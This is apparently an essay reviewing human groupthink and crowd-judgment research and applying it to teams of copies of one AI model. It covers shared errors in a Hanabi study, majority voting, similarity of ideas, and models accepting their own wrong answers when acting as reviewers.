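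A weakness of all these studies is that the historians and coders knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that it had worked badly. Researchers have also tended to look for groupthink only in decisions that went wrong. In a study of the space shuttle Challenger launch, for instance, Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official inquiry and found twice as many that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. They had no successful launch for comparison, and they conceded that any theory of poor decision-making might have fitted as well.

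Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. In one of the earliest, by Flowers in 1977, students played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Their leaders had learned either to invite discussion or to press for their own solution. Groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

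Later experiments followed a similar pattern. Leana (1985) found that groups of people who knew each other held back less information than groups of strangers, contrary to the theory. Groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, though their members privately agreed with the group's decision less than members of other groups did. Esser reports a 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, which pooled the results of nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion may do harm when it rests on personal liking and the group is large.

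The best experimental evidence for Janis's original idea comes from Turner and colleagues (1992). To make some groups cohesive, they gave the members labels to wear and had them discuss what they had in common. They also threatened some groups by telling them that a video of them would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but they made better ones if they had an excuse ready for failure, which suggests that they were protecting the group's image. However, groups with neither cohesion nor threat also made poor decisions.

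The effect of leadership has held up best, but Aldag and Fuller think that even this may be partly a matter of definition, since a leader who does not allow open discussion of alternatives will almost inevitably have a group that discusses few of them. They add that no study had tested the whole model or produced results that all agreed with it. Esser was more sympathetic, and valued the theory mainly for the research it had prompted. Little had changed by 2011, when *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) counted 24 variables in the model and found that experiments had adequately tested only a few.

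In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron proposed an explanation of groupthink that keeps the symptoms but drops most of the conditions thought to cause them. He argued that self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and exaggerated confidence occur in all sorts of groups, including strangers doing an unimportant task in a laboratory. If so, comparing cohesive groups with other groups will show little difference, because both have the symptoms. Baron proposed three conditions that are much easier to meet: people identify with the group at least a little, the group has a recognisable view, and members are unsure of their own judgment.

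Aldag and Fuller would object that if most groups seek consensus, finding that a failed group did so does not help explain why it failed. This seems right as a criticism of Janis's explanation. But Baron's argument still implies that, in practice, one cannot assume a group is safe just because its members have no loyalty to each other.

### Information that never comes up

People can also fail to pool what they know even when no one suppresses a doubt. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Everyone knows A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. But each person knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, and no two people know the same ones. Each therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses in A, and three strengths and two weaknesses in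 B. All three prefer B, though together they know enough to see that A is better. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives this example of what psychologists call a hidden profile.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the rest, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes but all four negative ones. The experimenters warned all the students that other members of their group might have information they themselves lacked.

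When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% when the information was split among members. Discussion made matters slightly worse. In the condition designed to make one rival look best to everybody, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Of the 47 groups across the whole experiment that started with one candidate ahead, 43 chose that candidate.

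Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of the four has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with split information remembered more good things about the winner, most of which every member had read beforehand.

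Two later meta-analyses confirmed the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. In that analysis, groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Jarrett (2009) describes the other, which covered 72 studies with 4,795 groups and found that groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows.

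The problem also persists when members have good reason to get the answer right. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave each attribute a numerical rating, so that members could not disagree about what counted as good, and paid them for choosing the best option. The groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

Making sure that every fact gets mentioned may not be enough for a group to decide correctly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people misleading partial information and then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Most still failed to pick the right candidate, even though no group was pressuring them. They had formed a preference from the first facts and judged the later ones by whether they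 supported it. Faulmüller, in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, likewise treats this as a failing of individuals that adds to the failings of discussion.

Cohesion can even help a group when its members hold different information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups try to identify the culprit in a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were most likely to succeed. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers mostly added up their opinions. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which closeness between members is the main danger.

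### Hearing other people's answers

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several other people, who were working for Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. Alone, people almost never got the task wrong, but with a unanimous majority against them they gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time. A single ally who answered correctly cut these errors by about three quarters. Errors also fell when one person gave a different wrong answer from the majority, so part of the majority's power came from being unanimous.

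Asch's majority could only mislead, but other people's answers usually contain some information, so it can be sensible to move towards them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing others' answers affects a group's average. They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's previous average for some questions, everyone's previous answers for others, and nothing for the rest. The students earned money for being close to the truth and had nothing to gain by agreeing.

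When students saw others' answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. (The researchers used a geometric mean for this estimate because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average.) By Page's formula for averaged predictions, the individual students must have become more accurate on average, since the variance of their answers fell while the group's error stayed about the same.

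That outsider may even be worse off. Before the students saw each other's answers, the wide spread of answers showed how uncertain they were. Afterwards the answers clustered more tightly, the truth lay nearer the edge of the cluster or outside it, and the students were more confident. A government that asked twelve such experts for advice would probably trust them too much.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked 5,180 people at a public event in Argentina eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the first answers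 from all 1,400 people in the groups with complete records.

A second try alone does not explain the gain. On the four questions that people had not discussed, answering again reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The groups' answers were also better than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining members' first answers, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

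The two experiments are more compatible than their titles suggest. Within Navajas's groups, people's answers also moved closer together, but these people exchanged reasons, while the Zurich students saw only numbers. The groups did not hear each other, and their answers ended up further apart than before, so their remaining errors partly cancelled when the researchers averaged them. The answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten people who had never talked. Averaging the revised answers of people from different groups gave about 26% less error than averaging those of people who had talked to each other.

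### Real dissent and assigned dissent

An obvious precaution against the power of unanimity is to make sure that someone disagrees. Janis recommended appointing a member as devil's advocate, to argue against the group's plan whatever their private opinion of it.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, spent much of her career studying people who persist in a minority view. Her main finding was that these dissenters can improve other people's thinking even when the dissenters are wrong, because the others look for more information and consider more options. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a dissenter who believed in the minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues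 found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. A likely reason is that people can more easily dismiss an objection when the person raising it may not believe it.

The evidence on hidden profiles is more mixed, though having a member who is already right helps more reliably than disagreement alone. Stasser and Titus expected that groups whose members favoured two different wrong candidates would argue more and so discover the right one. But only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, against 24% of the groups in which most people favoured the same wrong one, a difference that could be chance. The seven groups that succeeded with split information all had at least two members who had preferred the best candidate from the start. In 2006, however, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups of three solved hidden profiles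 more often when the members disagreed beforehand, even when none of them began with the right answer.

Dissent also has drawbacks. It takes time, and a persuasive dissenter can talk a group out of a correct decision. Nemeth herself accepted that agreeing with the majority is desirable when the majority is right. However, group members usually cannot tell in advance whether it is right.

### Which differences between people help

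More diverse teams perform only slightly better on average. The best evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues, which combined 615 reports on diversity and team performance. It covered differences in demographics (such as age, sex and ethnicity), job-related background, and how people think. The average correlation with performance was positive but below 0.1 for all three, which means each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well teams did. The relationship was somewhat stronger for work that was complex or called for new ideas.

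These averages do not contradict the theory of diverse judges. One person can correct another when they have different information or use methods that fail in different places. Two people of different ages and nationalities may make the same mistake in a calculation because they read the same textbook, while two sisters may know of different problems because they have worked for different companies. Demographic variety helps only to the extent that it brings such differences to the task and the group uses them. The hidden-profile experiments show that a group can vote for the worse candidate even when its members together have every fact they need.

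### Janis's conditions among copies of a model

Copies of one model meet Janis's condition of homogeneity more completely than any human group could. Many of Kennedy's advisers came from the same few universities, but no two had exactly the same education, and each had a life outside the White House. In McCauley's analysis, the three best predictors of groupthink were homogeneity, insulation from outsiders, and a leader who promotes a plan. But McCauley analyzed only eight decisions, and none involved a group nearly as uniform as a set of copies.

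Encouraging members to speak up might have helped Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, because Schlesinger had doubts about the plan. It would not expose a blind spot shared by every copy of an AI model, because no copy would have doubts to raise.

Insulation depends on how people set the team up. Copies that only exchange messages with each other are insulated, however many there are, but a copy that can run the code, search for documents or ask a person is not. There is little evidence on insulation in human groups. Esser found only one laboratory study, in which insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but also consulted experts more often, which the theory would not predict.

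The human evidence is stronger for leadership, and many teams of agents have something like a leader, a copy that divides up the work and instructs the rest. If it tells a reviewer "the fix looks correct, please confirm", it is acting much like the directive leaders in the experiments. Any effect on the copies might have quite a different cause, though. Students may defer to a leader out of politeness or respect for rank, while a copy might continue in the direction its prompt suggests, as models did in the experiments that planted wrong answers in their conversations. Either way, it is easy to compare reviews with and without the leader's opinion in the prompt.

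Of the conditions that lead to groupthink, a lack of methodical procedure is the easiest for a developer to fix. Esser cites a study of the jury in the 1984 drug trial of the car maker John DeLorean. The jury showed no symptoms of groupthink although most of the conditions were present, and the researchers gave the main credit to its methodical way of working. A jury needs self-discipline to keep to its procedure, but a program can enforce one by collecting each copy's answer before showing that copy any of the others, and by preventing the team from continuing until it has listed alternatives.

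The analogy between human groups and copies of a model is weakest for cohesion. Fear of exclusion and loyalty to colleagues have no established counterpart in copies. Training a model to be agreeable might produce similar behaviour without the motive, but that hypothesis needs to be tested. Even if copies lack loyalty, this offers little reassurance, because cohesion was a weak predictor of groupthink even among people. The strongest predictors in the studies of people, directive leadership and poor procedure, can exist in a team whose members feel nothing for each other.

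Similarly, a copy's conversation can contain sources of stress, such as a deadline, a threat or a long record of failed attempts, and this text may well change what the copy writes. It is not known whether the change resembles the defensive thinking that Janis described. Even in the historical cases that Tetlock analyzed, stressful situations did little to predict groupthink.

The human studies therefore give good reasons to look for certain failures among copies, but they don't show how common those failures are among copies or whether the same remedies will work. Some of the reasoning carries over more safely, such as the arithmetic of hidden profiles, which doesn't depend on human motives. If four copies have read different documents and each mentions only part of what it read, facts that all of them know will come up more often than facts that only one knows. But a copy can also pass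 on its whole document, which a person working from memory cannot do, and only hidden-profile tests on language models can show whether the other copies would weigh it properly.

The benefits of discussion are less certain than its dangers to carry over to copies of one AI model. Navajas's groups gained by exchanging reasons and then by averaging across groups whose errors differed. Groups of copies may all err in the same direction, in which case averaging them will correct little. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that exchanging reasons may also fail to help weaker models.

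Experiments on copies can answer some questions that historians could not. McCauley had to infer from memoirs whether Kennedy's advisers had been persuaded or were only going along. With a model, a researcher can save the conversation just before a copy hears the others, then rerun it many times with a different majority, with or without reasons, or with no majority. The researcher can also test whether dissent has to be sincere. One copy could receive real evidence against the majority's answer while another is only told to disagree, and the other members need not know which is which.

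## Experiments in which copies answer separately

In the simplest experiment on copies, researchers give several of them the same question separately and count how often they make the same mistake. No copy sees another's answer, so conformity can't cause the shared mistakes.

### Three copies reading a Hanabi player

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in the right order. The team loses a life for each wrong play and scores zero if it runs out of lives.

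Beaumaster and Schrater complicated the game in their October 2026 study by having each of four players secretly follow one of two conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number means "keep these cards". Under convention B, the meanings are reversed. To give a useful hint, a player must work out which convention the receiver follows, and the only evidence is how the receiver reacted to earlier hints.

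Beaumaster and Schrater generated the first two rounds of 250 games and gave the transcripts to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The prompt described both conventions. Each model read each transcript in four separate samples and named a convention for every player. In a four-player game, three players observe each teammate. Beaumaster and Schrater used a different sample for each observer and counted how often all three were wrong about the same teammate.

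The table covers only teammates who had received a hint, about three quarters of all teammates. The last column uses the joint-failure formula for the effective number of judges.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if independent | Judges that three copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
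| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and a single copy of Opus 5.5 about 11%. If copies erred independently, all three would have been wrong 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus. The actual rates were 16% and 9%. Most of the errors that Opus still makes are in blind spots its copies share. When one copy of Opus misread a teammate, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a second and third copy of Opus therefore helped very little.

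The shared errors also lowered scores when Beaumaster and Schrater simulated games in which the players acted on these readings. On their scale, a team that gives only hints that are safe under either convention scores 0, and a team that knows everyone's convention scores 1. With five lives, teams of copies scored 0.15 to 0.19 lower than teams with the same accuracy but independent errors. When one observer misreads a player, another can still give the right hint in time to save an important card, unless all three have misread the player.

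The models could only guess about teammates who had received no hint, and the copies guessed alike. Most answered "A", the convention that the prompt listed first, and Opus did so 89% of the time. Three coin tosses would all be wrong for 12.5% of these teammates, but the study's figures imply that three copies of Opus were all wrong for roughly 38%.

To test whether this default came from the label or the meaning, Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two definitions and ran the models another 5,000 times. The preference mostly stayed with the label. On hinted teammates, three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 judges. Beaumaster and Schrater also gave the swapped labels to half of each team's copies, so the two halves no longer shared a default guess. These teams still did worse than teams with independent errors in all 12 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in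 only three.

More reasoning did not help either. On half the games, Opus also worked at maximum reasoning effort and wrote 13 times as many tokens per answer. It judged 87% of hinted teammates correctly at both settings, and its three copies were worth 1.10 judges. Only the blind guesses changed, with the share of "A" falling from 89% to 69%.

Mixing models reduced joint failures somewhat. When each player ran on a different Claude model, all three observers misjudged 7.5% of hinted teammates, compared with 9.0% when every player was a copy of Opus. The mixed team's members were individually weaker, though, and were wrong 17% of the time. A team of three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini also had a joint failure rate of 7.5%, with still weaker members.

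These results come from a narrow task with two possible answers and variations on a single prompt, so the exact figures may not apply to reviewing code or contracts. The way joint failure lagged behind accuracy is more likely to apply, because Beaumaster and Schrater also found it in people.

A reanalysis covered three large sets of human judgments: 2,571 people labelling small photographs, 2,442 people naming the emotion in short clips, and 6,608 forecasters predicting world events. Three people judging the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For both the clips and the forecasts, it was 2.7 times as often. The photographs probably stand out because people rarely mislabel an ordinary picture, so most of their errors fall on a few ambiguous ones. Joint failures were between 1.6 and 3.8 times as common among the least accurate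 people as among the most accurate. If errors were independent, they would be between 2.7 and 46 times as common.

The most accurate tenth of the forecasters are convenient to compare with Opus because, if errors were independent, three of these forecasters would all be wrong on 0.15% of questions, as would three copies of Opus. The three forecasters were actually all wrong on 2.95%, about a third of the rate for Opus. By the joint-failure formula, the three forecasters were equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges, and the three copies to about 1.1. The comparison is rough because the tasks are so different, but it suggests that copies are considerably more uniform than skilled people.

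The forecasters were randomly assigned to training courses, and those who took the same course shared no more errors than those who took different ones. But forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. They may not have been assigned to teams at random, so something other than communication could explain the difference.

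### Asking one model 25 times

People often deal with a model's unreliable answers by asking several times and taking the most common answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes answers more truthful when no one can check them. Five open models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion weights, answered yes-or-no questions: 100 about facts, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The researchers took 25 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 more at 1.0.

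They tried five rules for combining the answers. The simplest was a majority vote. The second chose the answer with the highest stated confidence, the third weighted each vote by its confidence, and the fourth weighted each vote by how popular the model expected that answer to be. The fifth chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say "yes", but on average they expect 92% to say so. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". This works if a minority knows the truth and also knows that most people don't.

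None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, majority voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B from 74% to 80% but left Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B at 70%. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as chance. With only 100 questions, the margin of error for a majority vote was roughly eight or nine points either way, so small gains are still possible.

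On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, every model was right less than 30% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will lower accuracy in this case, but the changes were small and went both ways. The surprisingly popular rule did so badly that choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. The scores were low partly because the exam's creators screened out questions that leading models could already answer.

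Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer for only 2.9% of model-question pairs.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts and misconceptions. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to respond to each by choosing A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more than their general preferences for certain letters would explain, by as much as 0.35 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers conclude that models share tendencies in how they process text as well as in what they know. The test compared different models, so it does not measure how much more often copies of one model would agree.

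### Why voting still helps in mathematics

Majority voting among samples has worked well in mathematics. Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, solved 56.5% of a set of school-level word problems when it wrote one solution to each, and 74.4% when it wrote 40 and the most common answer was taken, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Majority voting doesn't use a verifier, a program that checks candidate answers and discards the wrong ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute success in mathematics to verifiers, so their explanation can't account for this gain.

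*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that copies that are right all give the same answer, while copies that are wrong can give different ones. If the answer to a problem is 42 and a model gets it right only 30% of the time, three of ten copies might answer 42 while the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The right answer then wins with three votes. On a yes-or-no question, the seven wrong copies would all give the same answer and outvote the three right ones. Yes-or-no questions are therefore the least favourable setting for voting in this respect, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

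Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, each of which can answer with or without a long written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi took eight samples per problem in each mode. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, the chance of a match was between 10% and 26%, depending on the model and mode. On multiple-choice tests, it was between 59% and 77%.

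Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, covering two models and five sets of questions. Several of the differences could be noise, but the pattern across all ten is unlikely to be. A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes are more alike. The Hanabi experiment found something similar when it compared weaker and stronger models. In Althoubi's experiment, differences in training can't be the cause, because the weights were the same.

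Voting still helped reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point for reasoning models and 3.5 points for others. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, and both groups gained about a quarter of the improvement still possible.

Copies of a model also share blind spots in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset. The most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers. This share is high partly because the problems were selected for having a wrong answer as the most common one. Even so, it means that drawing more samples would rarely have made the correct answer win. On AIME, where answers vary more,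 the top wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of wrong answers.

Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions is harder to improve by voting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for one small model and on 66% for another. On these problems, the model's most frequent answer is wrong, and voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen. The average score can still rise if the gains on other problems are large enough.

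Copies of a model can agree strongly on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Agreement among a model's samples predicted a right answer only weakly, though better on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions but slightly more accurate. Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options, much as the Hanabi readers favoured the convention listed first.

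Grading also has few possible answers. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested repeated calls to one model that scored student work with a prompt from the education non-profit Khan Academy. On chance-corrected scales where 1 is perfect, agreement between calls was 0.89 to 0.97, while agreement between a single call and human graders was only 0.56 to 0.75. Combining several calls did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

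### How alike one model's ideas are

Many tasks, such as listing what could go wrong with a plan, have no single right answer. If every copy thinks of the same risks, using many copies as reviewers produces no more distinct warnings than using one, even though no copy has made an error in the usual sense.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to each of 25 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A sampling method meant to increase variety, run at a temperature of 2, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as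 similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the measurement on metaphors from 15 other models and found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model. They dispute what this number means, because two answers to "Write a metaphor about time" have the same subject and usually a similar length and style, whatever they compare time to. Pairs of answers with quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests are therefore a poor baseline. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

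Some of the similarity remains in a fairer comparison. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as expressing different ideas. When they had a model label the ideas directly, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time included a river. Across twelve topics, asking for startling imagery or for something most models would not write cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

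It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. People have long compared time to a river, and models might only be copying that habit accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from people online for comparison, but stopped because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Interpreting shared errors also requires a baseline, the amount of agreement one would expect from models whose errors have no special connection. If three copies all miss a question, the question may be hard for every model, or their own model may have a blind spot there. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

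Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If that were all we knew, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, so that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right. Even if their errors on any given question are independent, the models will agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the hard ones. Their overall agreement is then 76%, eight points higher than before, only because the questions differ in difficulty.

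Jo and colleagues tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results, covering 72 and 451 models. With baselines based on accuracy alone, models seemed to err together a great deal. The researchers then used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. In their version,

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier questions, and a_i measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Once d_i could vary from question to question, much of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

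Models may still share many blind spots despite this result, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models' failures. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared. If the data came from ten copies of one model, every blind spot would look like a very hard question, and the method would find no shared error left to explain. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect among the most uniform models.

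Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so a more elaborate statistical method can't settle the matter. They recommend deciding in advance which kinds of agreement the baseline should allow for and reporting results under several baselines.

Their argument casts some doubt on how Beaumaster and Schrater divided up the errors in Hanabi. Counting all teammates, three copies of Opus were wrong together 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Difficulty alone, estimated from the five models' own errors, would make them wrong together 11.2 times as often, which leaves a factor of 1.66 for model-specific error. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 showed no excess over difficulty, so model-specific error seemed to be greater in more accurate models.

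The factor for Opus may be too low. Four of the five models were Claude models, so the calculation would attribute most of any blind spot they share to difficulty. The habit of guessing "A" creates the same problem. Without a hint, players who follow convention B are no harder to read than those who follow A. But if most models guess "A", they will get the B players wrong, and the calculation will count those players as difficult. The swapped-label test showed that the preference for "A" came mostly from the label.

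Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating difficulty from how much people disagree, which a model's blind spots don't affect. Kohli used questions with answers from 100 people each. On the main set, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the accuracy that a panel of nine models lost to correlated errors, or 13.5% with finer categories. It explained no more than about a third on any set.

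Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure, because some questions are easy for people but hard for every model available at the time, as counting the letters in a word once was. With a human baseline, such failures would count as blind spots, even though switching to another model would not have fixed them.

The better baseline therefore depends on the decision. A company choosing between a second copy and a different model needs to know which errors other models would also make, so the baseline should be difficulty for models. That baseline is less suitable for deciding whether to add a human reviewer, who may catch errors that every model makes.

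The cause of shared errors doesn't affect how many judges a set of copies is worth. Three copies of Opus were all wrong about the same 9% of hinted teammates, and a fourth copy would seldom have helped. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because changing models can remove only the model-specific errors. The members of the mixed Claude team were still all wrong about 7.5% of hinted teammates. Correcting much of that remainder may require better evidence, or waiting to act until it arrives. In another of Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi tests, a statistical program inferred the conventions that teammates were using. Teams did better in all 30 versions when players withheld risky hints from teammates whose convention the program had not yet worked out.

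## Experiments in which one copy reviews another's work

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer only has to substitute a proposed solution back into an equation to check it. A copy reviewing another's work might therefore catch an error that it would have made if it had answered the question itself. Experiments in which copies only answer separately can't show whether this happens.

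Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and reports fluid on the left side when it is on the right. A reviewing copy might approve the report because it misreads the image in the same way, or because it rates reports more highly when they read like its own. If the review takes place in the same conversation, the model might also approve the report to stay consistent with what it has already written.

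Each explanation needs a different experiment. To test for shared errors, researchers can give a reviewer wrong answers from several models, hide which model wrote each one, and see whether the reviewer accepts its own more often. To test for self-preference, they have to compare texts of equal quality and include good work, because a model that favours its own style should overrate its good work too. To test the effect of the conversation, they need to have the model review the same text both as its own earlier message and in a new session that leaves out the conversation that produced it.

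### Accepting one's own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that can read images, three of them specialised in medicine, for shared errors. The models answered questions about images from five medical collections, for example where an abnormality was or which disease was present. The researchers kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge each one in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments, and because all the answers were wrong, a model made a mistake whenever it accepted one.

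Simply counting how many of its own errors each model accepted would be misleading. A lenient reviewer accepts many errors, its own included, and some models' errors are convincing to everyone. Jin and colleagues therefore used a regression that, leaving out some terms, has the form

log odds of acceptance = reviewer's leniency + how convincing the author's errors are + extra if reviewer and author are the same model.

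The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose a reviewer accepts two thirds of other models' errors, for odds of 2, and the reviewer's own errors are convincing enough to raise any reviewer's odds by a factor of 1.5. If nothing else linked author and reviewer, it would accept its own errors with odds of 2 × 1.5 = 3, or 75% of the time. If it accepts 90% of them, for odds of 9, the odds ratio for its own errors is 9/3, or 3. The full regression also accounts for differences between the datasets and for questions that are harder to judge, either for every reviewer or for one in particular.

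An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a model treats its own errors like anyone else's. All six were well above that.

| Reviewing model | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
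| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

If a reviewer would otherwise accept 60% of errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own errors, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%.

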